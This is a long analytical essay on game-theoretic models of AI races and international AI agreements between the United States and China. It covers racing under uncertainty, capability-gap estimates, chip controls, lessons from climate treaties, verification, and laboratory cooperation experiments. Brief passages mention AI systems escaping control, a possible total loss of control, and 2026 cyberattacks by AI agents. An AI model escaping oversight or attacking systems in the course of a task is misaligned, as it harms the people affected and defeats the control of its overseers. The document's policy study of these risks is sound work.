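In Gan's model, the countries know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, consider what happens when they don't. Two states race to build a dangerous technology. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, so choosing more safety slows the state down. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. The winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a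 disaster that would ruin both states.

A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − E, where E (enmity) measures how bad it is to lose to this rival. The result also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. In a fully decisive race, the better-performing state always wins.

If each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which suspect they are behind and cut corners to compensate. If capabilities are public, the danger depends on the gap in capability. In a fully decisive race, the probability of disaster is 1 − (gap / E), and it is zero once the gap reaches E. With E = 0.9, disaster is almost certain when the states are nearly level and 50 per cent likely when the gap is 0.45.

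Publishing capabilities therefore makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, and harder if they learn they are close. In simulations with E = 0.9, publication made the race safer on average unless the race was so decisive that a performance lead of 0.1 gave a state more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning. States that did not know their own capability were always at least as careful as those that did, because they could not tell whether cutting corners would help.

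Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the Soviet Union did not prove it. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly revealed a close race in space, and President Eisenhower gave speed a higher priority. These cases fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

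This model doesn't include an agreement, but its payoffs can be used to test one. Suppose two states in a fully decisive race with E = 0.9 agree to choose full safety. If they are evenly matched, each has an even chance of winning, so the agreement is worth 0.55 to each. A state that secretly took slightly less care would be sure to win, which would be worth almost 1 to it. An open race would be worth 0. By the formula used for Gan's game, inspectors would need a 45 per cent chance of exposing a cheat in time.

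If one state has a lead of 0.45, it is certain to win under the agreement and has no reason to cheat. For the follower, the agreement is worth only 0.1, an open race 0.05 and successful cheating 0.55. To deter cheating, inspectors would now need a 90 per cent chance of exposing it in time. Applying the same safety rule to both states would preserve the leader's advantage and so tempt the follower to cheat, as in Gan's example.

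Inspectors would also reveal the size of the gap between two states, which could help them if it was large. But if the gap was small and the race was decisive, knowing this might make the states compete more recklessly if the agreement later collapsed.

### A follower close enough to gamble

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, close races are the most dangerous. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a close race is sometimes safer than one with a clear leader.

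In the model, two states learn about a technology by chance over time and can reach three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Only a state at the third level can deploy without risk. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces a state's payoff by a smaller amount that depends on enmity.

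A follower at the first level has no safer version to fall back on, so it must take a large risk if it wants to compete. If it reaches the second level, it can get the same performance more safely. In one numerical example, an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compared with 1 per cent for an attempt one level below.

The follower gambles while it is behind if it would strongly mind losing and its weaker technology is likely to work. If either condition fails, it waits, and the danger rises if it catches up and both states start deploying. Stafford and colleagues compare the follower to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. While the follower is gambling, the leader may also take more risks, to win before the follower causes a disaster. A follower that gambled while behind becomes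 more careful once it is level.

The two models give different results for close races because they rest on different assumptions about catching up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, catching up only makes a follower a stronger competitor, while in Stafford and colleagues' model the follower also learns how to use the technology safely. The second assumption seems less suitable for a company that catches up through distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), because such a company could gain capability without learning much about safety.

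Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. If it is above about 20 per cent, they can settle on neither doing so. Research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore lead both to deploy. Under Gan's pause, shared safety research helped because the agreement also stopped both countries from developing more capable models.

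Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing bargain also worked only when the gap was moderate. The two models measure the gap differently, but together they suggest that the follower most willing to gamble might also accept a deal.

### When cooperation costs the leader too much

Some agreements fail because the stronger country would never want to join. *Game-Theoretic Framework for International AI Cooperation* (Wu, 2025) gives an example in which China is the stronger country and India the weaker one. China chooses whether to share its AI technology or keep a monopoly, and India chooses whether to seek cooperation or do its own research. Each cell gives India's payoff first.

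| | China shares | China keeps a monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| India seeks cooperation | 5, 6 | 3, 8 |
| India does its own research | 4, 10 | 4, 7 |

Cooperation is India's best outcome and China's worst. Wu reasons that India would use Chinese technology to take market share from China, and that licence fees would not make up for the loss. China gets its highest payoff when it offers to share and India doesn't accept, because China then improves its reputation without giving anything away.

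Wu concludes that both countries should make concessions, but these payoffs can't support full cooperation. If China shares one time in five, at random, it gets 7.6 on average whatever India does. No threat by India can push China below that, so no discount factor would make it accept the 6 it gets from full cooperation. A payment from India wouldn't help either, because China would need at least 1.6, while India can guarantee itself 4 by working alone and so gains only 1 from cooperating.

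Wu also suggests that China could share basic technology and keep its most advanced work to itself. That might work, but it is a different agreement with different payoffs, which Wu does not specify. Even if India transferred its whole gain of 1 to China, the agreement would have to be worth at least 6.6 to China before the transfer.

Wu acknowledges that the numbers are invented. The model also includes no shared danger, and cooperation could be worthwhile for China if it reduced one. The example is therefore a warning about commercial technology sharing, and is less relevant to agreements to prevent a disaster.

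### How far apart the United States and China are

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from almost nothing to most of a year, partly because they measure different things.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026, the best open models, whose weights can be downloaded, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. This figure is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because American companies release some open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China's top models were behind by "several months or more".

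The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), said that the gap had "effectively closed" and put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months. By October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 per cent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).

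A difference in scores can't be converted directly into time, since a follower might need a few weeks or a year to improve by 3 per cent. The estimated gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds that open models are eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or very similar ones, so the longer estimate is probably closer to the real gap.

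In Gan's model, a difference of a few months in how far the follower lags the leader can determine whether an agreement starts. A follower that copied nothing and had a quarter of the leader's compute would have to be at least 4.9 months behind. A seven-month lag would therefore be long enough, but it would be too short if the follower had half the leader's compute.

The gap in compute is even harder to measure. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, an American model from xAI, took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, a Chinese model from Alibaba, while training OpenAI's GPT-5 took only about four times as much. An agreement in Gan's example could last between 8 and 19 months if the first ratio described the two countries' research compute, but would last less than two and a half months or never start if the second did. All three models date from 2025,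 and the computation used to train one model is weak evidence of how much a whole country could devote to a secret programme.

These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. American researchers can examine many of the leading Chinese models on Epoch AI's list because their weights are downloadable. Most of the American models' weights are not, so China may know less about how far behind it is than the United States knows about how far ahead it is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a state is most likely to cut corners when it suspects it is behind but can't see its rival's capability.

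### How chip controls may change the gap

The gap may be about to widen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This was a forecast, made when the new chip rules had been in force for only about a week.

Chip controls mainly slow a follower's own research, while a crackdown on distillation makes copying harder. Gan estimates how each would affect the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause.

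| Change | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halves | 13.3 |
| Follower's own research slows by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Copying slows by half | 14.9 |

The effect on how long an agreement lasts can be larger than these figures suggest. In Gan's equations, a follower whose own research is a quarter slower reaches any given speed about five months later. If nothing else changed, the agreement would last until about month 24 instead of month 18.9. If the growth of the follower's research capacity were halved, it would still need about nine months to catch up in month 27, when only nine months of the 36-month pause would remain, so a breakout would no longer become fast enough to end the agreement early.

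But controls would probably also weaken the follower's position in a race, and Gan's model does not include this effect. If slowing the follower's research by a quarter also cut its share of control from 50 to 45 per cent, the agreement would last only until about month 16, which is shorter than with no controls. A fall of about three percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit.

The slowdown might not last, either, because a follower that learned to make its own chips could expand its compute whatever the US decided. Controls could also change how a follower behaves before any agreement exists. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower that was level and falls slightly behind takes more risks if the rivals are hostile and its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning.

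## Whether partial agreements lead to lasting ones

The first agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development is likely to be modest as long as the gap between them is uncertain and shifting. It could make a stronger agreement easier or harder to reach or keep. Environmental economists have studied this question because countries renegotiate their climate commitments every few years.

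### How a weak agreement can get in the way

A weak agreement can reduce the incentive to reach a stronger one. Suppose the two countries already observe a modest slowdown worth 2 a round to each, and are considering a pause worth 3. As before, a race is worth 1 and advancing alone is worth 5. The pause would gain each country only 1 a round, compared with 2 if they were still racing, so each will give up less to get it.

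The slowdown can also make the pause harder to keep. If the countries responded to a breach of the pause by falling back on the slowdown instead of racing, the punishment would be milder, and the lowest δ at which they complied would rise from 0.5 to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2) = 0.67. Negotiators could specify that a breach of the pause cancels both agreements, but after a breach both countries would be tempted to restore the slowdown.

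A slowdown that put inspectors in place could more than make up for this. If the inspectors halved the time it took to detect and answer a breach, the threshold would fall to 0.67², or about 0.44.

### Why expected renegotiation discourages investment

Harstad shows that a series of short agreements can leave countries worse off than no agreement. In his model, countries negotiate limits on emissions but decide for themselves how much to invest in green technology. A country that has already invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others insist that it make the largest cuts. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

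Suppose green technology costs a country 5 and will save it 8 when the next limits take effect. If its one negotiating partner can claim half of the saving by demanding larger cuts, the country keeps only 4, so it loses 1 by investing. Countries also invest less because they expect the coming negotiations to solve part of the problem. They can't credibly promise to refuse to negotiate, because they will still gain from negotiating even if they haven't invested.

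A long agreement avoids the hold-up problem by fixing the limits in advance, which lets each country keep what it saves. But nobody knows what the limits should be decades from now. The best length is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain and longer when the hold-up problem is worse. An agreement that has to be short should set stricter limits, since these give countries a reason to invest.

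Harstad also suggests keeping strict terms in force as the default while countries renegotiate. Countries that had not prepared for those terms would be uncomfortable with them, and so would bargain from a weak position. Every country would therefore have a reason to invest beforehand, and they could then agree to relax the terms. Governments would seem to be repeatedly breaking their promises, but in the model this arrangement can produce the best outcome.

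For AI, the hold-up problem applies most directly to tools that make limits easier to live with, such as verification equipment. The effect is the opposite for computer chips. The prospect of renegotiation would encourage a country to build data centres, because more computing power would strengthen its position in the next negotiation. Harstad discusses a similar case, in which countries invest in "brown" technology, such as drilling equipment, that makes pollution more tempting. A self-enforcing agreement may then have to limit the equipment as well as the emissions. An AI pause may likewise have to limit the growth of compute, because that growth ended the pause early in Gan's example.

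Short agreements can be useful when an important country stays out. In another version of Harstad's model, the remaining members sign for only one period, hoping the missing country will join next time. They invest little in the meantime, which hurts that country too and gives it a reason to join. With δ = 0.9, this threat can sustain an agreement among as many as 21 countries if the cost of green technology rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. If the cost of green technology rises twice as steeply, the limit is four.

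Amodei's plan would raise the same choice if China stayed out. A short agreement would leave room for China to join later. But the threat behind Harstad's result would probably be missing, because a country outside an AI agreement might want its rivals to invest less.

### Lasting success after repeated failure

Countries may abandon several weak agreements before they reach one worth keeping. *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Karp and Sakamoto, 2018) shows how this can happen even if no country can commit for more than one period.

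In each period of the model, any country can dissolve the existing agreement and reopen negotiations. A new group of members then forms, and nobody knows beforehand which countries will be in it. In an example with 15 countries, impatient countries form a group of three, drop it at the next opportunity and form another. If the countries are patient enough that δ is above 0.588, larger, lasting agreements also become possible.

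Members drop a small agreement because they have little to lose by trying again. Next time they might belong to a large agreement, or benefit from one without joining. They keep a large agreement because if one member left, the others would no longer find it worth keeping and would reopen negotiations, which might well produce another group of three. Reopening negotiations doesn't require anyone to carry out a painful punishment, so this threat doesn't have the weakness of threatening an endless race, which both sides would want to call off.

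The result depends on what countries believe about their chances. If they thought another large agreement would come easily, members would leave the present one in the hope of benefiting from the next without joining it. If they thought success very unlikely, they would settle for something mediocre. Karp and Sakamoto call the belief in between sober optimism. Their formulas give the following figures for the largest lasting agreement at each level of patience:

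| Discount factor (δ) | Members | Chance of success in each round | Average number of rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5 | At most 0.5% | At least 200 |
| 0.7 | 7 | About 11% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 37% to 47% | 2 to 3 |

Patient countries thus reach a larger agreement and reach it sooner.

This result is less relevant to the United States and China than to a wider group of countries that share the burden of reducing AI risks. Reopening negotiations is attractive partly because a country might end up outside the next agreement while others do the work. Neither the United States nor China can expect this, since neither is likely to hold back while the other races to develop AI.

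The model also assumes that a failed round does not make the next one harder. In AI, countries have time to advance after each failure. Suppose δ would otherwise be 0.9, but after each failed round there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends before the countries can negotiate again. This lowers δ to 0.72. Even if every country fares the same when the race ends, the largest lasting agreement shrinks from 15 members to seven, and the chance of reaching it in time is less than 40 per cent. If one country could win outright, it would have another reason to let the talks fail.

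### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

A first agreement could require a lot from a few countries or a little from many. Harstad measures an agreement's depth by the weight, w, that each member must give to the other members' interests. When w = 1, a member must count those interests as fully as its own. In his simplest model, an agreement can have no more than 1 + 2/w members, so the limit is three when w = 1 and 11 when w = 0.2.

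In this example, each member contributes as much under the shallow agreement as under the first one. A member's contribution is proportional to w multiplied by the number of other members, which is 1 × 2 = 2 in the first agreement and 0.2 × 10 = 2 in the shallow one. The shallow agreement has 11 members instead of 3, so its total contribution is almost four times as large. The lowest δ at which members comply also falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

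*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models how agreements develop over time when countries can join or leave at any moment. Members contribute to a lasting public benefit, such as a more stable climate, only if their own benefit, plus the other members' benefit multiplied by a weight w, covers the cost. When w is low, more members are needed to meet this condition. If one member left, the others would stop contributing, which gives each a reason to stay.

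Contributions made late have less time to pay off before the model's final date. The agreement therefore needs more and more members, and it ends when even all the countries together would not be enough. In an example with 120 countries and a horizon of 10 periods, the formulas give these results:

| | Deep agreement (w = 0.8) | Shallow agreement (w = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the start | 3 | 6 |
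| Members after 5 periods | 4 | 12 |
| Members after 9 periods | 16 | 60 |
| When the agreement ends | 9.87 | 9.50 |

The shallow agreement ends slightly sooner, but it does more good while it lasts. Whether the world is still better off after it ends depends on the numbers chosen for the model.

As evidence, Colombo and colleagues note that membership grew in all six real agreements they examined. The Kyoto Protocol went from five ratifications to 101 in five years, while the World Heritage Convention, which they treat as a deeper agreement, went from one to 34. This evidence is weak because they judge the depth of each agreement instead of measuring it, and because a ratification does not show how much a country contributes.

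The argument for broad agreements assumes many similar countries whose contributions add up. If sixty countries cut emissions, they can make up for one that doesn't, but countries without advanced AI can't make up for a rival that keeps racing, however many of them join. With only two countries, shallower terms can't attract new members, and in this model they only make the agreement end sooner or prevent it from starting. A broad AI agreement could still help if it included countries that make chips or host data centres, because fewer sites would be beyond inspectors' reach.

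### Four possible first steps

Countries could begin with measures that don't limit AI development much, or at all. Such a measure helps a later agreement if it raises C (the value of mutual restraint), lowers T (the value of advancing alone), shortens the time needed to detect a breach, or reveals whether a government means to comply.

| First step | Raises C | Lowers T | Shortens detection | Reveals intentions |
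|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Slightly | If it changes beliefs about the danger | For accidents, not secret projects | When a report is embarrassing |
| Joint work on verification | Yes, by making limits cheaper to check | Not directly | Yes | Somewhat |
| Joint safety research | Yes | No, and it may raise T | No | Slightly |
| Conditional treaty | Once it takes effect | Depends on the condition | If audits begin early | Little at signing |

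Incident reporting is the furthest advanced, since Washington and Beijing have already agreed on a channel for it. A government that breaks an agreement in secret won't report itself, so the channel is a poor way to catch cheating. Its main value may be that governments learn more about the danger. If reports of systems escaping control convinced both governments that advancing alone was worth 2 instead of 5, they would be in an assurance game. A report is most convincing when it embarrasses the government that makes it. General warnings about danger are easier to dismiss as tactics, as both governments did with Amodei's.

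Joint work on verification passes the most tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which made later arms control easier. Joint work could also make monitoring cheaper, and cheaper monitoring greatly extended the pause in Gan's example. Sharing the cost of the tools from the start would reduce the hold-up problem, because neither country could wait for the other to pay.

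In such work, one country might plant a hidden weakness in equipment that both will use, or learn secrets from the other's engineers. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, shows how rules can limit these risks. The country under observation could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own, and the treaty fixed which sensors the aircraft could carry.

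Safety research is harder to judge because it can also make AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers and improves performance as well as safety. Research on whether models could help people build biological or nuclear weapons may expose military secrets. Some safety measures are easier to share. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

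Even harmless research can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose it raises C from 3 to 3.2. It also makes advancing alone safer, which raises T from 5 to 5.5, and makes a race safer, which raises R from 1 to 1.5. Every outcome is better, yet the δ needed for compliance rises from 0.5 to 0.575. As under Gan's pause, joint safety research works best alongside limits on capability.

Countries could also sign a treaty now that would restrict development only under stated conditions, such as the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The treaty would require audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and of its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

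Governments may find this easier to sign than a pause because they give up less at first. For the same reason, signing is weak evidence that they would comply once the institutes order a pause. Whether they comply may depend on why the pause was ordered. The temptation to continue will be greatest if a model is close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. If the institutes instead act on evidence that developers are losing control, T may fall, and both countries may want to stop anyway.

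The condition also has to be clear enough that neither country can deny it has been met. Proposed thresholds for oversight range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ training operations, a 10,000-fold difference, and negotiators would have to keep lowering the chosen figure as better algorithms achieved the same capabilities with less computation. Safety tests are not decisive either. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon, and Britain's AI Security Institute says its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Strict default terms, as Harstad suggests, might help. If a pause continued until both countries agreed to lift it, neither could end it by prolonging the argument. But a country content to keep its lead could refuse to lift the pause until it got better terms.

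### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that gradual steps will be enough. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, they argue that rapid progress may be possible only after a crisis has made inaction too damaging. A crisis shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally block them. Their examples include the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which led to nuclear safety agreements that Cold War tensions had held up.

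They think a crisis is most likely to have this effect if it has a clear cause, harms all the major powers alike, and happens in a field with trusted experts and working institutions. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions and led to stricter international rules for banks. COVID-19 didn't meet them, and although it caused an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths, it led to few lasting international rules or institutions. Governments disputed its origin, blamed one another and competed for vaccines.

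The condition that harm be shared fits the game-theoretic models. A disaster that frightens both governments lowers T for both. If it hurts only one, the other may be as tempted to advance as before, or may see a chance to catch up. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were a poor basis for a joint response in this respect, because Beijing could regard them as an American company's failure.

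Three case studies can't show how often a crisis leads to lasting rules, and AI may differ from all three. Banks, hospitals and governments survived those crises and could write new rules. There might be no later negotiation if people completely lost control of AI, or if a secret project gave one country a decisive advantage. A frightening event could also speed up a race, as Sputnik did.

Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend preparing before a crisis. Modest first steps can be part of that preparation, because governments may respond to a crisis by strengthening an institution that already exists. After the 2008 financial crisis, they strengthened an existing forum, which became the Financial Stability Board and now coordinates financial regulation. But a weak institution can also stay weak after a disaster. The World Health Organization had no enforcement powers before COVID-19,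 and governments did not give it any afterwards.

They also want governments to draft treaties in advance. American officials had prepared an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in cooling, years before other countries were ready to accept it. Once there was political support in 2016, negotiators could finish the agreement relatively quickly. A draft would also reduce the risk of a weak agreement becoming the fallback, because governments would have a stronger one ready to adopt. But an AI treaty would go out of date faster than one about refrigerants. Some researchers think limits on training computation need revising every couple of months, so a draft written years earlier might regulate the wrong models by the time anyone signed it.

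## What laboratory games and past treaties show

The models so far assume that players know their payoffs and choose well. Economists have tested that assumption by paying people to play the same games. Past treaties are a different test, because governments had real agreements to keep or break.

### How a laboratory game imitates the future

Experimenters can't run an endless game in a laboratory, so they give each round a fixed chance of being followed by another. This chance serves as the discount factor, δ, as in the AI race game described earlier. Participants seem to understand this fairly well. In one experiment, games with continuation probabilities of 50 and 75 per cent had expected lengths of two and four rounds, and participants guessed 1.96 and 3.81 on average.

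Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016, published in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2018) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants from 15 papers. Each participant played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with the same partner throughout each game. The table shows the survey's estimates of how many people cooperate in the first round when payoffs are equivalent to T = 4, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0.

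| Chance that the game continues | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 89.5% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People cooperate more when the game is likely to continue, as the theory predicts, but they have to learn to. Cooperation rates with the shortest and longest expected futures differ by only 13 percentage points in people's first game, but by 61 in their fifteenth. A larger temptation (T) lowers cooperation. If T is 5 instead of 4, the survey's equation gives about 75 per cent for the bottom right figure.

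Governments negotiating an AI agreement would have far more time and advice than students in a laboratory, but not fourteen practice games. Their situation may be closer to the first column, where the prospect of future dealings made little difference.

### Why meeting the threshold is not enough

The trigger-strategy condition gives the lowest δ at which mutual restraint can be an equilibrium. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare games that meet this condition with games that don't. In the first round of the seventh game, 49 per cent of participants cooperated if the condition held, and 14 per cent if it did not. Meeting the condition therefore made cooperation much more likely, but about half of the participants still defected when it was met.

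Much of the variation depends on S, the payoff from restraint while the other side advances. The trigger-strategy condition leaves S out, but real players can't be sure that the other side will cooperate. Two of the experiments had the same continuation probability, 87.5 per cent, and both easily met the condition. In one, a player who cooperated alone got only slightly less than the payoff from mutual defection, and 86 per cent cooperated. In the other, a player who cooperated alone got much less than that payoff, and only about a third cooperated.

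In the first of those games, a trigger strategy was worth using if there was at least a 5 per cent chance that the other player would use one too. In the second, the chance had to be at least 35 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette find high cooperation only when this threshold is low. When it is above 50 per cent, people cooperate about as rarely as in a single-round game.

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and S = 0), the required confidence falls to one half when δ is 0.6, somewhat above the threshold of 0.5. If being left behind is much worse, with S = −6, the threshold stays at 0.5, but δ must reach 0.82 before the required confidence falls to one half. A country that fears disaster if its rival cheats may therefore refuse an agreement that, according to the standard formula, it should keep.

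People can fail to cooperate even when they know how the other player will behave. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer and were told that it would follow a trigger strategy, cooperating until they defected and defecting in every round after that. The payoffs made cooperation the better choice whenever the probability of another round was above 50 per cent. Among students in the main experiment, first-round cooperation rose from 10 per cent when that probability was 10 per cent to 76 per cent when it was 70 per cent. But only 2 per cent of the students made the right choice in every round of every game. Just over half cooperated at least once after defecting, although they knew that the computer would no longer cooperate. Others began by cooperating and then defected in a round that they guessed would be the last.

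The last mistake was guessing when the game would end. Each round had the same chance of being the last, so a participant who found cooperation worthwhile at the start had no reason to stop later. Governments could make a similar guess about when the AI race will end, and an agreement could then fail even though its terms were no less attractive than before.

### Unequal payoffs in the laboratory

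In the models of unequal countries, whether an agreement lasts depends on the country with the most to gain by cheating. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* with 770 university students in the United States and Spain. Each student played ten games, keeping the same partner within a game and switching to a new one for the next. The roll of a 20-sided die determined whether each game continued.

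In every version, T was 10, R was 3 and S was 0. Only C, the payoff from mutual cooperation, varied.

| Payoffs from mutual cooperation | Lowest δ for the player who gains least | Cooperation at δ = 0.1 | Cooperation at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0.14 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6 | 0.57 | 12% | 32% |
| 6 and 6 | 0.57 | 11% | 34% |

Raising one player's payoff from 6 to 9 did not increase cooperation above the level reached when both players got 6, because the other player was still as tempted to defect as before. The inequality itself did not measurably reduce cooperation. When the players swapped roles every round, so that each got 9 half of the time, cooperation rose to 50 per cent at δ = 0.8. Two countries might similarly take turns receiving a benefit that they can't divide, such as control over a joint project.

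Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud (2007), in *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that inequality reduced cooperation. Participants played 40 rounds with the same partner. In the high-payoff game, each player earned 12 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 18 and the other player earned 0. In the low-payoff game, all payoffs were a third lower. In the unequal game, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones. Cooperation averaged 59 per cent in the high-payoff game, 70 per cent in the low-payoff game and 39 per cent in the unequal game.

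Cutting all of a player's payoffs by a third does not change the relative payoffs of cooperating and cheating, so players who cared only about their own earnings should have cooperated as much as before. The poorer players were more likely to defect after both had cooperated, possibly to even out the earnings. The richer players tried to start cooperation more often and put up with more defection. Beckenkamp and colleagues also describe a 1973 experiment in which tripling one player's payoffs lowered cooperation from 39 to 31 per cent, with the poorer players cooperating 25 per cent of the time and the richer ones 37 per cent.

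The experiments differ in several ways. In the 2007 study, the poorer player was worse off even when both players defected, and players kept the same partner in every round. The experiments don't settle whether resentment adds to the problem of weak incentives. Both are consistent with giving more to the party that gains least, which in an AI agreement could be either the leader or the follower.

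Large inequalities can make cooperation impossible. *Social dilemmas among unequals* examines a game in which players decide how much of their wealth to contribute to a common project. If one player owns nearly everything, the others' future contributions are too small to make contributing worthwhile for that player. But if the players differ in productivity, full cooperation may require some inequality in wealth.

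### When players can't be sure who cheated

Inspectors of an AI agreement would sometimes raise false alarms. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied a similar problem in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, with 384 participants at Harvard. A computer sometimes reversed a player's choice. The other player saw only the result, and could not tell a mistake from a deliberate defection. Each round had an 87.5 per cent chance of being followed by another.

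In the version with the highest reward for cooperation, only frequent errors reduced cooperation. Participants cooperated 78 per cent of the time when there were no errors, 82 per cent when one choice in 16 was switched and 59 per cent when one in eight was. With one choice in eight switched and lower rewards, they cooperated 32 per cent of the time where no cooperative equilibrium was possible in theory, and at least 49 per cent where one was.

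Participants coped with the errors by being slow to punish. In the error-prone games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time in the round after their partner's first defection, against 13 to 42 per cent in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and some later tried to restore cooperation. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records one attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

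Players may also disagree about what happened. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three versions of a game with a 90 per cent chance of continuing after each round. In the first, players saw each other's choices exactly. In the other two, they saw reports that were wrong 10 per cent of the time. Both players saw all the reports in the second version, while in the third each saw only the report about the other player, much as two governments might rely on their own intelligence agencies. In theory, cooperation is very hard to sustain in the third version, yet participants cooperated about as often as in the other two and were again slow to punish.

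Tolerating an apparent breach makes sense only if missing one real breach would do limited damage. In the Harvard game with the highest rewards, waiting for a second defection would raise the lowest δ that can sustain cooperation from 0.25 to 0.5, if we ignore errors, which is still well below the game's actual δ of 0.875. In an AI race, waiting for a second finding could use up most of the time available to respond. Participants also saw each result immediately. None of these experiments let a player cheat for several rounds before anyone could notice, so they are better evidence about false alarms than about a secret breakout.

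In theory, a threat of endless punishment is weak if both sides would rather cancel the punishment. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an experiment on this in which partners could discuss their plans. If such threats didn't work, the partners could have sustained only a medium level of effort, but they rarely chose that level. They did use short punishments more often when the theory favoured doing so. People do not always dismiss a threat that both sides would regret carrying out, but governments with years to renegotiate might.

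### How far the laboratory results apply to governments

Participants in the Harvard experiment earned $22 on average, and those in the 2023 inequality experiment about $18. A mistake cost them a few cents. A government could lose a war or much of its power by misjudging its rival, so it would probably think harder, but it might also be more afraid to trust anyone. The tests against a computer included a broader group of people recruited online, and only 1 per cent of them followed the theory perfectly, so the errors are not confined to students. These results are still weak evidence about cabinets, which deliberate in groups and answer to voters or a ruling party.

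Most of these games also have only two players, while an AI agreement might have more. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) found that cooperation fell as they added players, even though they adjusted the payoffs so that the lowest δ that could sustain cooperation stayed the same.

The experimenter sets the payoffs and tells everyone what they are, so an experiment can show whether people respond to T, C, R and S, but can't show what those values are for AI. Sceptics of AI agreements also worry most that a player could end the game by cheating successfully, whereas the laboratory game ends only by chance.

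### What treaties can and can't test

Treaties involve real governments and large stakes, but governments mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep. A high rate of compliance with signed treaties is therefore weak evidence that countries would keep a more demanding one that nobody has signed. A country that complies may also only be doing what it would have done without the treaty.

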